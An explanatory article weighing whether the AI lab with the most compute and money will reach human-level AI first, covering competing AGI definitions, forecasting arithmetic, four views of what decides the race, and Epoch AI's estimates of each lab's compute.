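# Will the AI Lab With the Most Compute and Money Reach Human-Level AI First?

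## What it means to reach human-level AI first

Human-level AI, also known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and they compete at the frontier, the field's word for the most capable models at a given date. Many forecasters name one company as the likely first to get there, usually because it has more computing power and money than its rivals. Such forecasts leave open what counts as human-level AI and what counts as being first, and either definition can change the answer.

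People in the field call an organisation that builds frontier models, or a division of a larger company that does so, a lab. The main contenders at the end of 2026 are:

- OpenAI, in San Francisco, which makes ChatGPT and released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026.
- Google DeepMind, the AI division of Google (itself part of Alphabet), which makes the Gemini models.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models.
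- Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division of Facebook's owner Meta, which makes the Muse models.
- SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's lab, formerly xAI and now part of the rocket company SpaceX, which makes Grok.
- The leading Chinese labs, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which publish many of their models for anyone to download.

### Measuring compute and capability

Compute is the computing power a lab can use, and it comes from specialised chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. A lab has to divide it between research, training and serving. Research means running many small trials to learn which designs, data and methods work. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers. Serving means running the finished model for its users, and every answer takes some computation. Because these uses compete, a lab with the most chips can have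 less left over for its next model than a rival with fewer customers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered Astra to a limited group of business customers first, partly to gain time to add capacity for what a spokesperson called "a very large model".

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, and a chip that calculates twice as fast counts as two. The conversion ignores memory, software quality and the links between chips, all of which affect how much useful work a lab gets from its hardware.

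Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as multiplications). The number of chips alone doesn't determine it. OpenAI's Aidan Clark told reporters that Astra was the first model the company had pre-trained (the first large stage of training) on more than 100,000 GPUs. If these were H100s, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, and they ran at 40% of that speed for 90 days, the total would be 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer chips or a longer run could double that figure with the same number of GPUs.

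None of these units shows how good the resulting model is. For that, the research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that it combines from many benchmarks, or standard tests. The method assumes that scores on a benchmark rise with capability along an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the curve to a large table of results gives a value of C for every model, even for two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. The index can rank models that outsiders have tested, but it omits models that labs keep private, and no value on it marks human-level AI.

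### Definitions of human-level AI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). This definition sets an economic standard with no requirement about how a system thinks, and it doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. OpenAI's wording has also varied. Forlini recalls a version that covered all economically valuable work, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans.

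*Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, gives a much more detailed definition. It requires AI that can do almost all human cognitive tasks at least as well as a median professional in the field. In practice, the AI must match human professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, at salaries up to the median for each job. Physical work does not count. An AI that keeps making critical errors a competent professional would avoid does not qualify, even if it excels at other things. A software developer's job, for instance, includes asking the right questions about requirements, working inside a large existing codebase and giving time estimates with a stated uncertainty. If AI researchers widely agree that someone has achieved AGI, their consensus overrides all the other criteria.

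A system can satisfy the charter but fail under the Manifold rules, or the reverse. An AI that outperformed people at 60% of all work would satisfy the charter but fail Manifold's 95% test. An AI that could do every remote job but no nursing, building or cooking would pass on Manifold but might fail on a literal reading of the charter, because much economically valuable work is physical.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, uses another standard in its long-running question on when the first general AI system will arrive. The system must hold a two-hour conversation without human judges telling it from a person, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do very well on both a broad academic exam and a set of programming problems. The car task requires robotics, which Manifold leaves out. A separate Metaculus question, *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?*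 (2025), opened in August 2025 and can stay open until the end of 2075, so it allows for winners that do not exist yet.

### Having it, revealing it, being recognised

The "first" lab could be the first to have a human-level system internally, the first to reveal one, or the first whose system a judge recognises. Manifold uses the second meaning. To win, a lab must have achieved human-level AI and be the first to reveal it publicly, through demonstrations, peer-reviewed papers or other evidence that people can verify. A lab that gets there in secret therefore loses to a slower rival that goes public sooner. The Metaculus title uses the word "develop", which on its face refers to the first lab to have the system, though a judge can hardly credit a system that nobody outside the lab has seen.

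Invented dates for three real labs show how much can turn on this.

| Lab | Has it internally | Reveals it | Outside panel confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2026 | June 2027 | September 2027 |
| Anthropic | February 2027 | March 2027 | October 2027 |
| Google DeepMind | April 2027 | May 2027 | July 2027 |

In this story OpenAI is the first to have human-level AI, but it holds the system back for safety tests. Anthropic is the first to reveal human-level AI because it demonstrates its system quickly, but it is slow to give outsiders access. Google DeepMind gives the panel full access at once and is the first to win recognition. A forecast that OpenAI would reach human-level AI first would be right only if "reach" means having the system, rather than revealing it or winning recognition for it.

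The example needs gaps of only a few months, which is realistic. *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a September 2026 analysis from the Chinese outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), puts the technical gap between frontier labs at a few months. Safety work can also delay a release. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add tests after finding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold. If the leader waits and the runner-up does not, a short lead can disappear before the public sees either model.

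Partnerships also raise the question of which partner gets the credit. Under Manifold's rules, it goes to the partner that clearly leads the core research, whoever pays for it. If Meta bought Anthropic and Anthropic's staff still led the work, Anthropic would get the credit. If no partner clearly leads, the order of the options on Manifold's list determines the winner. Manifold lists OpenAI and Microsoft as one option, while Metaculus lists OpenAI by itself.

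### The claims of 2026

These distinctions matter for interpreting what OpenAI's leaders said in the late summer of 2026. *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), TIME's August cover story, drew on two weeks at the company's headquarters and more than two hours with its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to a Chinese account of the piece, 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026). 钛媒体 reports that Altman said that month that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there.

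Altman's forecast is only about OpenAI having the system, not releasing it. He sets the definition, and his company decides whether the system meets it. 钛媒体 points out that OpenAI could meet the deadline without customers, regulators or competitors being able to check. Chen's 80% is likewise a share of a total that only OpenAI can see. Announcing that the system exists would not be enough to win on Manifold, because the rules require verifiable evidence.

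Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further when Astra came out on 3 September. When reporters asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model." According to Constantin's account of the launch, he also said "I think we're there", but left readers to judge. OpenAI itself did not officially call Astra AGI, as Horne (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, and Altman reportedly dismissed AGI declarations as marketing. On 29 September Altman announced a narrower milestone, saying OpenAI had met its goal of building an AI research intern, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'We now have an AI research intern'*.

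Brockman's claim is easier to examine than Altman's because paying customers can use Astra. The launch figures fall short of Manifold's bar. OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes a task. A benchmark is not a sample of jobs, and people do not score 100% on such tests either, but this result is hard to reconcile with professional competence in 95% of remote work. Researchers also had no consensus that could have overridden the test. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that large language models cannot lead to AGI.

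Brockman had been even vaguer in an interview recorded before the launch (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). According to a Chinese summary by 卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. All three are OpenAI models, so he seems to have been unsure only about the date. But if the threshold is low enough for the model before Astra to cross, another lab may have crossed it before OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in early June 2026, about a month before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, and in August 爱范儿 described OpenAI as catching up on models.

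OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its long-time backer, used to give "AGI" a legal meaning. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts was to verify the claim. The companies have since loosened those terms, and under an April 2026 revision, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a New Stack report on the Astra briefing, where a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

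A new judge would have to decide how to test, and that choice can change the result. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, against 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Franzen warns that the models may have run under different configurations. According to 钛媒体, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, recorded 62.7% for Astra with neutral software around the model and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which preserved the model's earlier reasoning. Labs have a financial reason to prefer the set-up that gives the higher score, because investors put money into whichever company looks closest to the goal, and that money buys more compute.

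### Why the probabilities must sum to 100%

Only one lab can be first under a given set of rules, so the probabilities for all possible winners, including "someone else", must sum to 100%. A person who gives OpenAI 45%, Google DeepMind 40% and Anthropic 35% has assigned 120% and needs to lower at least one of those estimates, even before counting Meta, SpaceXAI or any lab in China.

Forecasters should give "someone else" more than a token probability. In late 2025, Manifold's options for another company, a government or coalition of governments, and a university or non-profit body together had about a fifth of the probability. Manifold does not list any Chinese lab separately, so a win for DeepSeek would count as "another company". On Metaculus, the three leading options left about a quarter for everyone else. This share should be larger for questions about the more distant future, because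 new labs can rise quickly. Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and xAI in 2023.

Manifold's rules contain one more trap for anyone who reads its percentages as chances of building human-level AI first. If nobody has succeeded by 2030, the question goes to whoever has made the most progress. A lab's probability therefore mixes two different events:

P(lab wins) = P(AGI in time) × P(lab is first, given AGI in time) + P(no AGI in time) × P(lab is furthest ahead, given no AGI in time)

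Suppose there is a 60% chance of human-level AI before the deadline. One lab has a 25% chance of being first if human-level AI arrives by then, and a 40% chance of being furthest ahead if it does not. The lab's correct market price is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.31. Its chance of reaching human-level AI first by the deadline is 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%, which is less than half that price.

Because the labs' chances of being first must add up to 100%, news that raises one lab's chance must also lower the others' combined chance. If a large new data centre lifts one lab from 25% to 40%, the others together must fall from 75% to 60%. If there is no reason to single out any of them, each keeps four-fifths of its earlier probability, so a rival at 20% drops to 16% even though its own work has not got worse.

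## Four views of what decides who is first

How much a new data centre should raise a lab's chance of being first depends on what decides the race. People in and around the labs give four main answers: compute and money, research talent, research done by AI itself, or no lasting advantage, because every lead disappears too quickly. Few of them give only one answer, and several have a company to promote.

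### Compute and money

People who think resources decide the race describe a loop. More training compute makes a more capable model, which attracts more customers, and their payments buy more compute. The lab that starts with the most pulls further ahead each time around. Elon Musk made a version of this argument to OpenAI's other founders in emails in 2018, and OpenAI now makes it too. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), calls the loop a "flywheel" in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She reports that OpenAI's compute, measured by the electricity it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that OpenAI could sell whatever capacity it had. The figures don't show how much each extra gigawatt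 improved the models.

For that step, people usually appeal to scaling laws, the measured relationships between training compute and model performance. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the bank Morgan Stanley had highlighted Musk's belief that ten times the training compute doubles a model's "intelligence". The bank's researchers thought the scaling laws behind the claim were holding. As a formula:

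intelligence ratio = 2^(log₁₀(compute ratio))

A lab with three times its rival's training compute would then have a model about 39% more intelligent. Musk's "intelligence" has no agreed unit, so the 39% is only a rough guide to how slowly the benefit of more compute grows.

OpenAI applied the argument to a named rival in April 2026, in a memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts for 2025, against its own 1.9. OpenAI expected Anthropic to reach 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 a year later, and planned to reach 30 itself by 2030. Under Musk's rule, the 2025 lead would give OpenAI only about 10% more intelligence, even if both labs put the same share of their compute into training. OpenAI's case therefore depended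 on the gap widening, as the company told investors it was. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) adds that OpenAI sent the memo after Anthropic announced a more powerful model, Mythos, so OpenAI had a reason to turn investors' attention from models to chips.

In June, OpenAI's Greg Brockman suggested that if the labs' models keep improving fast and roughly in step, the lab with the most compute will eventually win. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* reports that his reason was demand. He estimated that 10 to 20 million people were using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, while ChatGPT had about a billion users who had yet to start. He said the world would not have enough compute to serve them all. This argument is about winning customers, and it applies to human-level AI only through Friar's loop, in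 which customers pay for the next model.

A leading lab needs investors because its customers may not pay enough to cover its spending. Besiroglu (2026), a co-founder of Epoch AI, points out that staying ahead typically costs a lab more in new compute than it earns from its existing models. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in early 2026. But money helps only if it can buy chips. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said that money was never his company's problem but that bans on chip shipments were.

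Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, started from similar premises and picked a different winner. "My guess is Google will win," he said in December 2025, in an interview for Business Insider's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says Google is 'beginning to overtake' OpenAI*. He gave four reasons:

- Google makes its own chips, which he called a "big advantage".
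- It has a lot of data centres.
- It has a lot of data.
- It has many very good researchers.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains Google's chip advantage in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*. Nvidia's profit margins are very high, and Google avoids paying them by designing its own hardware to fit its own software. Google also started early on building data centres, which take a long time to complete. It therefore gets more compute per dollar than a lab that depends on Nvidia.

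OpenAI has since narrowed that difference. Friar (2026) reports in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip for serving models, handled more work per kilowatt than the commercial systems in a public benchmark. Because the chip is for serving, it does little to change what OpenAI pays for training.

Hinton gave no probability, deadline or definition of winning with his guess, and the interview compared Google only with OpenAI. He had worked at Google until 2023, and the company was about to announce a donation of 10 million Canadian dollars towards a professorship in his name. His list also includes researchers, so his guess was not based only on hardware.

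### Research talent

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a lab that has concentrated on research instead of products. In November 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the field had spent about five years following one method, which was to train bigger models with more data and compute. He argued that the data will run out and that models still generalise far worse than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each manoeuvre, while a model needs far more examples and fails more easily in new conditions. Sutskever doesn't believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he thinks the world now has "more companies than ideas". If he is right about scale, someone has to find a better method.

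Good ideas have often needed few chips. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two GPUs. In 2017, the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 GPUs for any one experiment. Sutskever estimates that those 64 equal about two of today's GPUs.

He also thinks that headline figures exaggerate the compute gap between labs. SSI had raised $3 billion, far less than its rivals, but they spend much of their compute on serving customers and much of their staff's time on product features. Compute efficiency, meaning how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of training compute, can then close what remains of the gap:

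effective compute = total compute × share left for research and training × compute efficiency

Suppose one lab has 10 units of compute and keeps 20% after serving its users, while another has 3 units and keeps 80%. If their methods are equally efficient, the smaller lab has 2.4 effective units and the larger lab has 2. If the smaller lab's methods are twice as efficient, it has 4.8.

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments alone at $5–6 billion a year, more than SSI had raised in total. He also asked how a small lab would know which of its 50 ideas was the next transformer, since the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute. Sutskever replied that large labs split their research across many projects, and that SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas. But he accepted Patel's history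 of the transformer and conceded that compute becomes one of the big differentiators when every lab works within the same paradigm. His argument is strongest if human-level AI needs a method that nobody has yet.

Lambert expects any such method to come from OpenAI, which has repeatedly turned new research ideas into products, including o1, its first reasoning model. He also stresses how labs organise their work. In January 2026 he credited Anthropic's success to an early bet on coding and to seeming the least chaotic of the labs.

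The other half of the case is that large budgets have failed to produce a lead. Musk's lab is the clearest recent example. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes him as saying in July that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that by November he was telling SpaceX staff that the company was falling behind. Renting chips to rivals had become a better business than building Grok. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it ordered arrives in December, and Google pays roughly $800 million.

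SpaceX's chips are hardly wasted if they earn that much, but they did not give SpaceX the best model. The rentals also make it harder to rank labs by compute. A lab with popular models can rent a rival's hardware, so a good model can lead to a large supply of compute as well as result from one.

Google's history does not clearly support either side. Hinton was surprised that Google had taken so long to overtake OpenAI, since it invented the transformer and had large chatbots before anyone else. He blamed Google's caution about its reputation after Microsoft's Tay chatbot posted racist messages in 2016. Google had the talent and the money but was unwilling to release a product.

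### Automated research

A third group thinks today's resources and staff matter mainly because they determine who automates AI research first. Human researchers are scarce and slow to train. Once AI can do their work, a lab can run as many copies as its chips allow, and those copies can build a better AI, which does the next round of research faster. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its *AI 2027* scenario on this mechanism.

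In February 2026, AI policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the leading American labs had begun automating large parts of their research and engineering. He expected each lab's effective workforce to grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts surveyed in 2025 said automating AI research could lead to an "intelligence explosion". They agreed only that this could happen, which doesn't settle whether one lab would pull far ahead of the others.

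Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He was writing about the United States and China, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, and offered this only as a possibility. Applying his argument to competition between American labs requires a further assumption, because they can hire each other's staff and buy the same chips in a way that Chinese labs can't.

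Automating research could settle which lab is first. Suppose lab A automates its research in January and lab B does so in April, and automation doubles each lab's research speed. By April, A has made six months of progress at the old pace, so its lead has grown from three months of progress to six. B is still three months behind on the calendar and will reach every later milestone three months after A. If human-level AI was two years away for A at the old pace, A gets there in one year, which leaves half as much time for something to go wrong for it.

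The order can still change if the labs speed up by different amounts. If B's research triples in speed while A's doubles, B needs eight months from April and finishes in December, a month before A. B might manage this with more chips, because the supply of chips limits how many AI researchers it can run and how many experiments those researchers can try. Ball's account similarly implies that if all the leading labs are automating at about the same time, the size of the speed-up may matter more than who started first.

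### No lead lasts

The best-known statement that no lab can hold a lead is "We have no moat", a document that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, circulated inside Google in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). A moat is a lasting advantage that competitors can't overcome. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the document in May, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) said in the introduction to *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* that they disagreed with it.

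Sernau's main evidence was the speed of volunteers. Meta had launched a language model, LLaMA, that February, and somebody leaked it within about a week. Hobbyists then adapted it using LoRA, a technique that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small correction to it. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA can express a change to the whole table as the product of two tables of 4,096 by 8, which have about 65,000 entries in total, or 256 times fewer. Sernau put the cost of such a correction at around $100. By early April, a Berkeley team had a small model, Koala, that people rated as equal to or better than ChatGPT more than half the time.

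He concluded that Google had "no secret sauce". He added that researchers were regularly leaving for other companies, so Google should assume its rivals knew everything it knew. In a race between labs, these researchers matter more than the hobbyists, because they take their ideas to a lab that has the chips to use them.

Sernau also predicted that open models would eventually eclipse OpenAI's unless it changed course. They have not done so yet, but the closed labs have not pulled far ahead either. In *The moat is moot*, an essay from 3 December, Nicolas (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January, up from three months before that. Some of the early open models learned from ChatGPT's published answers, a method that works well for keeping close to a leading model but poorly for overtaking it.

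Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher and author, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2026 that no company would have technology the others lacked, mainly because researchers keep changing jobs. He expected the labs to go on leapfrogging each other, with the newest model usually the best.

If the labs do take turns leading, the winner may be the one whose turn it is when human-level AI comes within reach. Suppose two labs alternate releases, every release beats all earlier models, and human-level AI is many releases away. If each release raises the record by the same amount, each lab has a 50% chance of getting there first, whichever is ahead today. If one lab's releases raise the record three times as far as the other's, its chance is 75%. Leapfrogging therefore gives the labs roughly equal chances only if their releases raise the record by similar amounts.

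Raschka expects budgets and hardware to separate the labs, even if ideas don't. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about methods for training models on scattered computers. The richest companies can quickly adopt any such method that works, and they can still afford expensive parts, such as ultra-fast memory, that others can't. Amodei made a related point after DeepSeek's R1 matched the best American reasoning models in some respects in January 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he wrote that several companies could make a good reasoning model at that moment, but that this would soon stop being true as everyone scaled up.

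Nicolas gives another reason to doubt that short leads mean an even race. Anthropic and OpenAI typically release a new model every eight weeks, and open models take about twice that long to catch up, so the same two companies keep regaining the advantage even though each one is brief. Customers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, paid 4.3 times as much for closed models as for open ones in January 2026 and 6.2 times as much in October, which suggests they don't consider the models interchangeable.

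### Where the views disagree

Brockman, Sutskever and Raschka draw different conclusions, but they agree that if all the labs use the same ideas, compute determines which one is ahead. They disagree largely about whether the labs will all have the ideas that matter, which depends on four factual questions.

If resources decide the race, the order of the labs by compute should predict their order by model quality, at least after allowing for the time it takes to turn chips into a model. A study from MIT examines part of this prediction. Any test has to count the compute a lab uses for research and training, including what it rents. Counting the compute each lab owns would credit SpaceX with chips that Anthropic rents from it.

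Sutskever's examples show that good researchers can produce a major idea with small experiments. Dwarkesh Patel objects that a lab then has to find out which ideas still work at full scale. If that takes the largest clusters, a richer lab may turn a talented small lab's discovery into human-level AI.

Whether automating AI research preserves a lab's lead depends on how much each lab speeds up and how easily rivals can copy the result. If the speed-up depends mostly on the number of chips, the lab with the most compute has the advantage. If it depends on having the AI system that is best at research, a small lead in model quality when automation begins could decide the race.

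The last question is how fast leads vanish. The time left until human-level AI matters as much as the size of the lead. A four-month lead is a strong advantage if human-level AI is six months away, but if it is five years away, rivals have many chances to catch up, and the leader has to keep finding new advantages to stay ahead.

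## Which lab leads on compute and funding

In December 2026 no lab clearly leads on both compute and money, so there is no clear favourite even if resources decide the race. OpenAI probably used the most compute at the end of 2025, and Google owns the most chips. Anthropic has higher revenue than OpenAI and has raised more from investors this year.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Labs rarely disclose exactly which chips they use, so outsiders have to estimate their compute. The most careful public estimates are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover all the compute a lab used for research, training and serving in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips.

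| Lab | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's own figure for its electrical capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip purchases and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's electrical capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip purchases and a guess at the lab's share |
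| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's statements about its data centres |

For each lab, Epoch AI drew the uncertain inputs at random many times and calculated the total each time. The median is the middle result, and the interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the inputs, which vary a lot in quality.

Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025. It assumed that OpenAI had added chips in the same mix that Nvidia was selling, then calculated how many chips that much power could run. It allowed a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts included overheads such as cooling, which would mean fewer chips. As a check, Epoch AI made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the main result.

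The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The 1.4-gigawatt figure came from the memo in which OpenAI told investors how far Anthropic lagged behind OpenAI. Epoch AI assumed that about half of this power ran Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does less computing per megawatt than Nvidia's newest chips. That gives an average of 865 H100e per megawatt, or about 1.19 million H100e across 1,377 megawatts. Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, which would suggest a wider gap, although Anthropic may have paid less per chip or added most of its capacity late in the year. On the other hand, a single Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e built for Anthropic.

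For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI multiplied three numbers:

Google's chips × share running × DeepMind's share = 4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind and its models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. The true share could easily be a third or two-thirds, which is the main reason DeepMind's interval is so wide. The estimate for Meta has the same weakness, because Meta uses much of its compute to choose posts and adverts for Facebook and Instagram users.

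Epoch AI had not replaced these estimates by late November 2026 and had made only one small revision. Its documentation now lists SpaceXAI at 635,000 H100e, because part of a new data centre may already have been running in December 2025.

### The chance that OpenAI was really ahead

OpenAI's median compute estimate is 10% above DeepMind's, but the intervals overlap almost completely. We can calculate the probability that OpenAI has more compute by assuming that the two estimates are independent and log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of each lab's compute follows a bell curve.

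1. On a bell curve, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. OpenAI's standard deviation, in logarithms, is therefore ln(2.185 / 1.251) / 3.29 = 0.170. DeepMind's is ln(2.549 / 1.008) / 3.29 = 0.282.
2. The gap between the medians is ln(1.743 / 1.583) = 0.096.
3. The standard deviation of the difference between the labs is √(0.170² + 0.282²) = 0.329.
4. The gap is 0.096 / 0.329 = 0.29 standard deviations above zero. About 62% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the chance that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind is about 62%.

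The chance that OpenAI had more than each of its four rivals is a little lower, since Anthropic or Meta might also have been ahead of it.

Neither assumption is exactly right. OpenAI's interval stretches further down than up, which a log-normal curve can't reproduce. The errors may also be correlated, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns about this when it comes to comparing intervals. For example, if Epoch AI has misjudged how long new chips take to start working, both estimates are affected. But even a correlation of 0.5 would raise the result only to about 65%.

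The same method gives a 92% chance that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic. That is a much safer claim, though it relies partly on what OpenAI has said about Anthropic.

### Owning chips, using them and training with them

The ranking by ownership is very different, with OpenAI and Anthropic owning almost no compute at the end of 2025. Google owned about 5 million H100e at that time, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About three-quarters of that was in TPUs, the chips Google designs. Epoch AI calculated from the same data that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's total.

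But DeepMind can't use most of the chips Google owns. Google rents many of them to outside customers, including Anthropic, and uses others for search, advertising, maps and translation. Epoch AI counts the TPUs Anthropic rents toward Anthropic's total, not DeepMind's.

Who owns the chips still matters for the future. Google could give DeepMind more of its fleet as contracts with customers end. Each additional 10% of the chips Google had running in December 2025 would have added about 340,000 H100e, more than all of Colossus 1, the SpaceX data centre in Memphis that Anthropic began renting in 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, warned in the prospectus for its share sale that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs". Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic is now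 arranging its own data centres to depend on them less.

A lab uses part of its compute to serve users, so not all of it is available for building the next model. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and the other half, roughly 0.9 million H100e, for research and development (R&D). In 2024, it used most of its R&D compute for experiments rather than for the final training of released models.

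DeepMind may have led in compute for R&D alone. In 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, compared with OpenAI's R&D spending of about $19 billion, but Google pays far less for each unit of compute. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind had around 1 million H100e for R&D. Anthropic spent more than half of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. If the same share applied to its chips in December, it had at least 0.6 million H100e for R&D, and its gap with OpenAI was narrower in R&D compute than in total compute.

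### Compute in 2026

Anthropic has been growing faster than OpenAI since then. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that the company's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's spending at $9.86 billion for the quarter and $18.8 billion for the first nine months, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025.

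OpenAI was still spending more than Anthropic, if it kept to its plan. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If that spending grew steadily at a rate of three times a year, OpenAI would spend about $13.7 billion in the third quarter, and Anthropic spent 72% as much. If Anthropic's spending quadruples each year while OpenAI's triples, Anthropic would catch up after ln(1 / 0.72) / ln(4/3) = 1.1 years, in the autumn of 2027.

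Spending is only a rough guide to computing power. About $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter bill went on short-term rentals at higher prices, so that money bought less compute than usual. Forecasts of electrical capacity also disagree. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, which would make them about equal. OpenAI's April memo had put Anthropic at only 3 to 4 gigawatts.

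SpaceX has expanded quickly, but SpaceXAI has not kept all the new chips. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in Memphis, and about 1.1 million remained for its own lab after the first rental to Anthropic. Google was due to take about 280,000 more from October, which would leave roughly 0.8 million before any new construction. Anthropic has also signed further deals.

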